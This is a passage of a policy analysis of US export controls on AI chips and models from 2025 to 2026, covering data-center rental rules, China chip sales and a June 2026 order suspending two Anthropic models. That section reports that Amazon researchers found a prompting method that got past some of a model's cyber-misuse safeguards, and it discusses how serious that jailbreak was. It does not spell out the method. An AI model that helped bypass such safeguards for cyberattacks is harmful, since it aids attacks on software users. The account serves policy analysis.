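On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing scheme, and would replace it later. The bureau said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). These complaints concern the rule's effects on American companies and friendly governments, both of which had protested. Trump was touring the Middle East that week, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that American executives were looking for AI investments there.

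The announcement made no concessions to China. On the same day, BIS published three guidance documents. In one, it warned that anyone in the world who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips was probably breaking American rules. In another, it reminded exporters that they might need a license if they knew their chips would train models for companies from China or other embargoed countries. The third listed warning signs of diversion. WilmerHale concluded that the new administration had kept the Diffusion Rule's strategic aim of denying American AI technology to adversaries, though it had dropped the caps on more than a hundred other countries.

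BIS took 18 months to produce the replacement, and the delay may have helped Chinese companies. On May 31, 2026, it issued guidance on their foreign subsidiaries. Asia Times reports that Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said BIS had to issue it because its lack of enforcement had "potentially inadvertently" let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and have AI chips made at TSMC without a license. McGuire had worked on the policy that Trump abandoned, so he isn't neutral.

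### Selling China the H20 and the H200

Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed faster. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced the government had promised it licenses, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. In December he said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue.

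These payments are hard to reconcile with ECRA, which permits controls for security and foreign policy. Paying the Treasury 15% of an H20's price does not make the chip less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. ECRA also forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 Trump turned to a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so the government could collect the tariff if H200s passed through the United States on their way to China.

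The BIS rule of January 2026 brought them there. It moved chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and required a test in the United States before export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists these among the things an applicant must certify:

- the customer has sufficient security procedures;
- there is enough supply of the chip in the United States;
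- making chips for China will not take factory capacity from American buyers;
- a third party in the United States has tested the chip's performance.

Two of these four conditions protect American buyers, as one would expect from a trade department. None covers how the Chinese customer tests its models.

The H200 has a TPP of about 15,832, or 3.3 times the 4,800 limit that BIS set in 2022, but only 29% of the TPP of Nvidia's newer B300, which stayed off limits. The rule therefore resembled the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022, which let China buy chips a generation or two behind the best. BIS administered both policies under the same Act.

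The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, called the new policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. It estimated that selling China a million H200s would increase the AI computing power China installed that year by 250%, which implies that China would otherwise have installed the equivalent of about 400,000. If BIS later applied the same formula to Blackwell chips, it could allow sales of 2.5 million GB300s and increase China's 2027 installations by more than 1,000%. These are estimates of what the rule could permit. BIS reviews applications case by case and doesn't have to approve any, and Chinese companies might not buy that many chips.

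Commerce was also promoting AI exports. In March 2026 its International Trade Administration invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for sale abroad. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called this a "dual-track approach" because BIS was also reportedly drafting a new tiered system of chip controls.

### The data-center control of November 2026

By 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this in mid-November, effective November 19, and presented it as a "logical extension" of the existing controls on shipping chips.

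The main part is an end-use control on data centers outside the United States. It applies when a data center gives companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or their foreign subsidiaries, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP." That figure is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts it into hardware:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips

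The limit is 95 servers with eight chips each, or 334 chips in total if the data center uses Nvidia's faster B200. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single customer could have imported more than twice as much computing power each year without a license.

A data center with 758 H100s could not train a frontier model quickly enough to be useful. Each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed, so together they would need about 4.2 years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Biden's officials had used as a threshold. The limit therefore also applies to smaller training jobs and to companies that rent chips to run a finished model.

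In practice the control works in stages:

1. Before shipping chips, the seller must find out how the data center checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the problem.
2. A seller that knows the data center will exceed the threshold needs a license. BIS reviews applications case by case.
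3. A data center that starts serving such customers after delivery needs a license of its own, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
4. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

BIS tried to anticipate ways around the rule. The rule counts computing power across data centers that pool their resources, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting one cluster between two sites. It also covers intermediaries, and a license may be necessary when a customer from a permitted country is training models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The one exemption is for systems used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as an online shop's recommendation system. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system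 that generates new content doesn't qualify.

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. The National Law Review points out that a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without triggering the new control, because those chips have not left the country. If the danger is what the company might train, renting in Virginia is no safer than renting in Malaysia, although American authorities can investigate a data center in Virginia more easily. An agency with power over computing services could have written one rule for both places.

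### Five more countries and the end of the weights control

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS cited a high risk of diversion to prohibited users. Companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore receive chips without a license, while its Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the BIS summary does not mention.

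A third set of changes covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and the rule gives them fewer ways to show otherwise. The remaining options depend partly on where the designer is headquartered, which also restricts designers in some friendly countries. Designers based in Israel, for example, can't count as "authorized," and those without separate approval face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

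BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. It removed control-list entry 4E091, which had required licenses for the weights of the most powerful closed models, though Commerce could still restrict a particular model by letter, as it had done to Anthropic in June. BIS also ended the program that approved data centers in advance if they met security standards. These changes removed the conditions that could most plausibly be called safety measures, but BIS continued to sort customers by country.

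BIS named harms similar to those in Biden's rules. The November document refers to weapons of mass destruction, more effective conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation." According to its summary, the aim is to stop companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

### Whether renting out a chip is an export

The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says BIS first advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed that advice in 2014. It now had to restrict cloud rentals under a statute about exports.

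The agency's solution was to regulate the use of chips instead of the sale of computing services. The November rule counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)." A server in Malaysia can therefore count as transferred without being moved, because its operator has taken on a Chinese customer.

WilmerHale doubts that ECRA gives BIS the authority for all of this. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. BIS could reply that an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power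 it already has, and that Congress has long allowed BIS to control how recipients use American goods. That reply is strongest where the rule attaches conditions to a new shipment of chips, and weaker for a foreign operator that received its chips years ago, when the published advice said that renting them out was not an export.

BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" based in China. BIS now said the rule had always covered data centers where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review mocked this as retroactive. Morrison Foerster called the bureau's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable."

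The legal difficulty supports the instrument explanation. Officials wanted to control access to computing power, but their statute covered the movement of goods, so they had to describe renting computing power as moving goods. Congress responded by trying to widen the bureau's export powers rather than create a regulator for data centers.

### A rule that BIS said others wrote

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 15 press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies often carry out White House instructions but rarely announce that someone else wrote their regulations.

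Christopher Padilla, a former Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, called the statement unprecedented and thought it might point to a breakdown in coordination between departments. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips* relays his comments from the South China Morning Post. WilmerHale also read the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

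If the statement is accurate, it is strong evidence against the mission explanation. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council, who had not spent their careers at BIS, produced a rule with the same military harms, country groups and processing thresholds as the rules BIS wrote. The bureau's culture can't be the only source of those features. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who amends the EAR has to work with definitions and country groups that BIS wrote earlier.

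The statement may also exaggerate. It appeared two days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Commerce on television, which gave the department a reason to distance itself from his rule. The Treasury and the council may have dictated the policy and left BIS staff to turn it into legal text. The rule went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and lists two BIS officials as contacts for regulatory and technical questions.

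Rush Doshi, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, blamed a scandal at Nvidia for the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on November 12 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at an Nvidia customer. The New York Times reported that American intelligence suspected her of spying for China, which China denies. The scandal may explain why the rule appeared that week, but the idea came earlier, since the technology site Gear Live was already discussing reports of a draft in August.

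### Megaspeed and the power to delay

The customer was Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of diverting some of the chips to China. Megaspeed denies this and says that inspections involving BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of diversion. Those parties have not publicly confirmed its account, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. BIS began investigating the company in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department.

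On November 13, Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. Rediff's *Nvidia-China chip row exposes Trump administration rift* (2026), which has a fuller version of the interview, quotes him as saying, "Commerce BIS has the pen." Under the EAR, a committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the list by majority vote. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the additions. If Bessent is right about who supported the listing, either the committee never voted or Commerce never acted on the result.

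News reports add detail, mostly from unnamed sources. IBTimes UK, relaying Axios, reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed since autumn 2025. When others brought up the company at meetings of deputies, Kessler reportedly answered, "That's a decision for the secretary." Axios also reported that Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on November 5. A Commerce spokesperson said the two men had no such conversation. The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the bureau's investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened in it.

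The delay fits a broader pattern. Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List for more than a year, according to a CNN report relayed by Republic World's *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy*. In December 2024 the bureau had used the same legal powers to add 140 names to the same list in a day.

Axios's sources said Lutnick resisted listing Megaspeed because doing so could worsen trade tensions with China, and Trump suggested that this might have been the reason. Lutnick may therefore have been protecting one of the president's aims, a calmer trade relationship, at the expense of another. Bessent claimed Trump had been "very clear" about which chips China could not have, but news reports differ on the cutoff Bessent gave. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) quotes him as ruling out anything above the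 H100, while Rediff has the A100. Either version conflicts with the January rule, which let BIS license the newer H200. On the day BIS published the November rule, Trump said selling China chips below the most advanced ones was "a good thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

The affair shows that which department houses an agency can matter even when the president sets the policy. Three Cabinet departments reportedly favored a listing, but Commerce could hold it up because it controlled the list. Commerce delayed a measure against a suspected supplier to China, which runs against the claim that its role tilted policy toward rivalry. The delay also seems to have come more from the secretary than from the bureau's staff. Congress has asked for explanations, and CBS News reported that Lutnick had agreed to testify before the Senate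 Banking Committee on December 10, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

### Direction and form

| Measure | Change in direction | How it sorts customers |
|---|---|---|
| License for the H20, April 2025 | Tighter on China | Destination |
| Diffusion Rule unenforced, May 2025 | Looser for most of the world | Removes the three tiers; older country groups remain |
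| H20 sales for a 15% share, August 2025 | Looser on China | Destination, with a payment |
| Case-by-case review, January 2026 | Looser on China | Destination and chip, with conditions on security and supply |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tighter on China and five other countries | Headquarters of the user, the recipient and the chip's designer |

The changes of direction rule out the idea that placing the controls in the bureau fixed the policy. They also weaken the mission explanation, under which the bureau's framing of AI should have lasted. The framing did last in the November rule, but the bureau itself says other people wrote it. A BIS with strong policy preferences of its own would not have moved so easily from refusing China the H20 to licensing the H200.

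The instrument explanation holds up best. Each time policy changed direction, officials still asked where a chip was going and who would use it, and they never made a license depend on whether a model was safe. Even the payments on the H20 applied only to sales in one country. When the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted to close the rental loophole, they had to work through BIS and its categories.

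The White House explanation accounts for the broad shifts of 2025 better than for the arguments of 2026, when Trump's own appointees disagreed about what he wanted. The trade-mission explanation becomes somewhat more plausible, since Commerce reportedly resisted the listing and BIS disowned the strictest rule of Trump's term. But that evidence is hard to interpret because Lutnick is reportedly friends with Jensen Huang, and a different secretary in the same department might have acted differently.

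Much else changed along with the president. Kessler replaced Alan Estevez as head of BIS. China had retaliated against some earlier controls, so restrictions now threatened a trade relationship that Trump wanted to calm. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made the H200 look less sensitive than it had in 2024, and Chinese companies learned to rent chips they could not buy. Any of these changes could have shifted the policy in a second Biden term. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that the agency did not determine the policy's direction than it is of how much influence the agency had.

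The comparison also does little to explain why safety stayed out of the export rules. Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety reporting on his first day in office, and his June 2026 order on testing models relied on companies' consent. A president who did not want to impose safety duties on American developers would probably have left them out of any agency's rules. Separating his preference from the limits of export licensing would require a case in which his government judged an American model dangerous and then used the export rules to deal with it.

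## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules against Anthropic, an American developer, because officials feared that people would misuse its newest models. This is the closest available test of the instrument mechanism. If export licenses sort people by nationality regardless of the danger, a worry about one model's safeguards should have led to a rule about foreigners.

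### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help a hacker.

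The release did not surprise the government. Anthropic had given officials a preview, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Events moved quickly after that:

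- June 11: Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raises the problem with senior officials, according to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*.
- June 12: Officials hold several calls with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. the company receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national can have the models. It shuts them down for everyone.
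- June 26: Lutnick allows more than 100 American institutions to have Mythos 5. Fable 5 stays offline.
- June 30: Commerce lifts the controls on both models.
- July 1: Anthropic restores access.

Americans lost access too because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. After June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which further partners should get Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over the stronger model without a license requirement.

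### The legal basis

The government did not publish the June 12 letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, but reporters obtained copies. According to Reuters, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. A Bloomberg report published in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts can both be right if Lutnick stated a legal ground without giving the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained that it received no specific details.

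Four House members, two from each party, explained what they believed was the order's legal basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They believed Commerce had combined an "is informed" letter under section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence, with ECRA's provision on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used the ECRA provision before, according to an export control expert cited by Reuters.

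Commerce can send an "is informed" letter at once, but the lawmakers pointed out that ECRA requires interagency consultation and public notice when Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

The letter's scope was also hard to reconcile with its stated reason. Lutnick cited the danger of military intelligence users in certain countries, yet he required a license for every "foreign person", including civilians in countries such as Britain. The lawmakers asked what facts supported finding any military intelligence risk.

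### Weights, outputs or any use

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things Commerce may have controlled.

The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights; they send requests over the internet to servers Anthropic controls. A license requirement for the weights would therefore mainly affect foreign employees who work with the model, including some of the researchers needed to repair its safeguards, and would not affect ordinary users.

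Commerce might instead have been controlling dangerous outputs. The EAR defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack software is controlled. If Fable 5 gave a foreigner instructions for using such software, the answer could arguably be an export. This interpretation comes closest to the government's stated worry, but most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones.

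Anthropic understood the order in the broadest way, with any use of the model by a foreigner counting as an export. This reading is the weakest legally because officials have not traditionally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export. The House wanted the Remote Access Security Act to close that gap. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes Lutnick as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover mere use.

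Lutnick's wording on June 12 didn't settle whether the order covered use of the models or only their weights, because he referred to the export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" and not to their use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a passage from his second letter that removes the license requirement for approved institutions "and their foreign national employees". A bank's employees use Mythos 5 remotely and don't hold its weights, so most of them would not have needed an exemption if Commerce had controlled only the weights. The passage suggests that Commerce was claiming power over use, although lawyers sometimes write an exemption more broadly than necessary to be safe.

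Nobody got a ruling from a court, because Commerce lifted the controls first.

### How serious the failure was

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, gave the government's account on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate before using export controls as a last resort.

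Anthropic's account differs on almost every point. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said the government and several outside groups had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

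After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while officials seem to have judged it by what the underlying model could do if more of its safeguards failed. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level of ability. On that view, it hardly matters that a weaker model could produce the same result, because the worry is what someone might get from the stronger model next.

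Anthropic's evidence on the bypass is more detailed than anything the government released, but the company had a product to defend. More than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls. James Lewis, a technology specialist at the think tank CEPA, argued that officials had exaggerated the risk and ignored the larger problem of companies selling software full of exploitable flaws. Lewis also doubts that AI poses any very grave danger, which partly explains his view of this bypass.

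Anthropic conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. Its argument was therefore about how much risk the government should accept from a model this capable. Neither the EAR nor Lutnick's letter set a standard for that.

### The charge of political motive

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration when the order came. It had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. When Commerce imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that each day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration,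 said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or extreme hawkishness about national security.

Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and some evidence supports him. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little to gain from harming it. Commerce also lifted the controls after 18 days, before the Pentagon dispute ended.

The government's treatment of other companies is mixed evidence on whether a grudge lay behind the order against Anthropic. Officials reportedly had no plans for similar orders on models with comparable cyber skills, but the White House did ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected that this should not become the normal process. The request came before OpenAI released its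 model, whereas Anthropic had already released its own and, by the government's account, refused to withdraw it. That difference could explain why Anthropic received an order rather than a request, though it doesn't rule out a grudge.

If officials secretly wanted to punish Anthropic, the case would be a weaker test of the instrument mechanism, because they would have cared less about whether a rule based on nationality suited the danger.

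### No review by other departments

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global reported. The departments that review license applications do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. A single chip sale can therefore get more formal scrutiny than a letter that shuts down a product with hundreds of millions of users.

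His answer does not fully address the lawmakers' objection. They had asked about the separate process for identifying an emerging technology, and the usual practice for "is informed" letters does not show that Commerce could skip that process.

Kessler would not say whether Jassy had contacted the White House about the models. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He said CAISI, not the bureau, was responsible for that evaluation.

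This answer is puzzling if Anthropic's later statement is accurate. The company wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Commerce had acted against, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may still have thought the old safeguards too weak for such a capable model, or it may have tested them only after June 12. The claim also comes from Anthropic, not CAISI. But Commerce has not published any technical finding that explains the order.

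BIS did not act alone, even though there was no formal review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in at least one call and told Amodei he was making a bad decision. The White House had led the attempt to get the model withdrawn, and the Commerce Secretary signed the letter himself. BIS mainly supplied the legal authority, and none of the accounts describes one of its officials proposing the order, so the bureau's own outlook probably doesn't explain why it was issued.

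### A rule about foreigners for a problem with safeguards

By Sacks's account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or take it down for everyone, including Americans. The letter that followed required licenses only for foreigners and justified them by the danger of foreign military intelligence. The instrument mechanism predicts this change. Officials were concerned about safety in general, but the power they used let them act only on the foreign part of that concern.

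The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. If it had been able to check every user's passport, it could have complied fully and still left the domestic danger in place. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 and tried the same bypass, while a British hospital lost access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in his country had been using the model.

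Officials may have expected a complete shutdown, which would make it less accidental. They knew Anthropic served a huge number of people, and they had just asked it to withdraw the model. But the letter did not require the company to cut off Americans, and Commerce could not have punished it for continuing to serve them. So whether the order protected Americans from one another depended on a limitation in Anthropic's systems.

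Some officials may also have been worried mainly about foreigners. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of using the bypass, although it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If these suspicions drove the decision, a rule based on nationality was less odd. Even then, a worldwide ban was far broader than the problem, and Anthropic already prohibited use from within China.

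Under the letter's terms, an American company with only American staff never needed permission to use Mythos 5. But the model had been shut down, so after the partial easing in June, Lutnick's list in effect decided which American institutions could have it, and export law had become a way to choose a product's domestic customers. When Commerce lifted the remaining controls, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, even though Trump's June 2 order had ruled out licensing.

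### What speed was worth

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Jassy's warning. No other agency had a comparable way to force Anthropic to act. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework in Trump's June order was not due until August 1. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting for the framework could have been a serious mistake.

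The June 2026 order supports the necessity claim better than anything in the Biden years, when BIS only asked American developers for information. By then BIS could make a developer withdraw a model, at least if foreigners used it.

Commerce also got some safety work in return for lifting the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Some of these commitments continued existing work. Still, export licensing can serve safety if officials use it to bargain over how a developer behaves.

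This arrangement was flawed because nobody outside the talks knew what the company had to do. The four House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether other models with the same abilities would face the same rule. Congress could have settled those questions in advance by statute. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies.

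Acting quickly may also do harm if developers learn to keep quiet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. The same worry lay behind CSER's proposal for a protected forum. So far the visible effect has been the opposite, since Anthropic promised to share more. But Anthropic made that promise while Commerce was deciding whether to let it sell its best product, so the promise is weak evidence of what a company would volunteer when its models are still secret.

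### Running faster or regulating at home

William Reinsch, who once ran export administration at Commerce, presents the order as a new version of an old problem in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Too little control lets adversaries get dangerous technology, but too much deprives American companies of the revenue that funds their next products and leads foreign buyers to turn to other suppliers or build their own. He says this happened with night vision equipment, satellites and encryption. He expected better safeguards to end the dispute with Anthropic, but he doubted that any technical fix would last. He would prefer that the United States compete by "running faster".

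That advice may be sound for export policy, but it doesn't address the problem that started this dispute. A faster American industry would produce more capable models, which would make any flaw in their safeguards more serious. Reinsch does say that uncontrolled access to AI is dangerous, but the two possible errors he describes both concern foreign buyers and rivals, not an American misusing an American model. This is only one column, but it shows how someone with long experience of export controls can describe a failure of safeguards as another choice between selling abroad and holding back.

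Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and researcher at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former intelligence budget official, would rather regulate AI models at home and keep them available abroad. They reject two assumptions they see behind American policy: that withholding AI from others will keep the United States ahead, and that regulating AI at home would let China take the lead. They accept that controls on a model with strong hacking abilities could be justifiable, but argue that cutting off a service overnight leads foreign customers to avoid American AI.

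Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They treat the Chinese company Z.ai's release of a model on June 13 as a response to the order. Z.ai could have changed its marketing in a day, but it must have built the model earlier. They also say that a ban on foreign nationals would shut most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. But many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, and by Rozenshtein's account an export control on the weights would not affect either group. The ban would therefore shut out a smaller share of engineers, though they could still include people the company needed.

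Their central proposal fits this case better than Reinsch's. A domestic safety rule could have required Anthropic to repair or withdraw Fable 5 for all its users without mentioning foreigners. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law, and Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress will have to create a proper framework if the government wants to switch models on and off. Until it does, officials who discover a dangerous flaw may again find that an export letter is the only order they can send within a day.

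## Whether the controls harmed or helped cooperation on AI safety

Many people who worry about AI support chip controls for safety's sake, and reject the tilt claim's premise that more rivalry with China means less AI safety. Some want fewer developers to be able to build the most powerful systems, and others think a country can be more careful when it has no close rival. If they are right, rivalry may have helped AI safety. Critics reply that the controls make it harder to cooperate with China, the only other country whose AI companies come close to America's.

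### Calling export controls "AI safety"

Zilan Qian, who writes about AI policy and China, made the critics' case in an essay called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". According to *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Silicon Ranch's reply in an online newsletter, she argued that Americans who describe chip controls as AI safety damage safety work in China and elsewhere. She described American researchers who shared their export-control work with Chinese colleagues or assumed those colleagues would support it. A Chinese scientist who has heard that keeping chips from China is a safety measure may become suspicious of the next safety proposal, even if it is only a shared test for dangerous models.

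Silicon Ranch accepts the anecdotes but blames the events they describe on the researchers' bad reasoning. The researchers reasoned that everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, that the spread of advanced AI makes one more likely, and that controls slow the spread, so everyone should support controls. They overlooked that controls also determine who keeps the technology. A researcher in Beijing can agree that few countries should have it and still object to the United States choosing itself as one of them. On this view, chip controls reduce the danger, but they are also political, and Americans shouldn't expect Chinese colleagues to help with them.

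The reply also argues that containing China and working with it on safety can happen at the same time, partly because different people do each. The US government and RAND, a research organization, work on controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. Silicon Ranch compares this to stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons while helping them with reactor safety. But most countries without nuclear weapons agreed by treaty not to build them, in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear power, whereas China has made no such agreement about chips.

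Silicon Ranch also concedes a good deal to Qian. It says that holding back China's frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily, because today's models seem well below a dangerous level. It proposes banning chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to chips through the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous work. The November 2026 rule on remote access did leave American data centers open to Chinese customers, but set no checks on what those customers train there.

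The disagreement is partly about what "safety" means. Silicon Ranch counts human rights abuses by an AI system's users as a safety problem, so a control that hinders mass surveillance is a safety measure almost by definition. Chip controls could make a disaster less likely even though they are not safety oversight.

### The argument from time

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, made a different case for the controls in June 2026, a few days after Commerce took Anthropic's models offline. In his interview with Schneider, he argued roughly as follows:

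1. Writing good rules for powerful AI is difficult and slow, and a badly written rule holds developers back.
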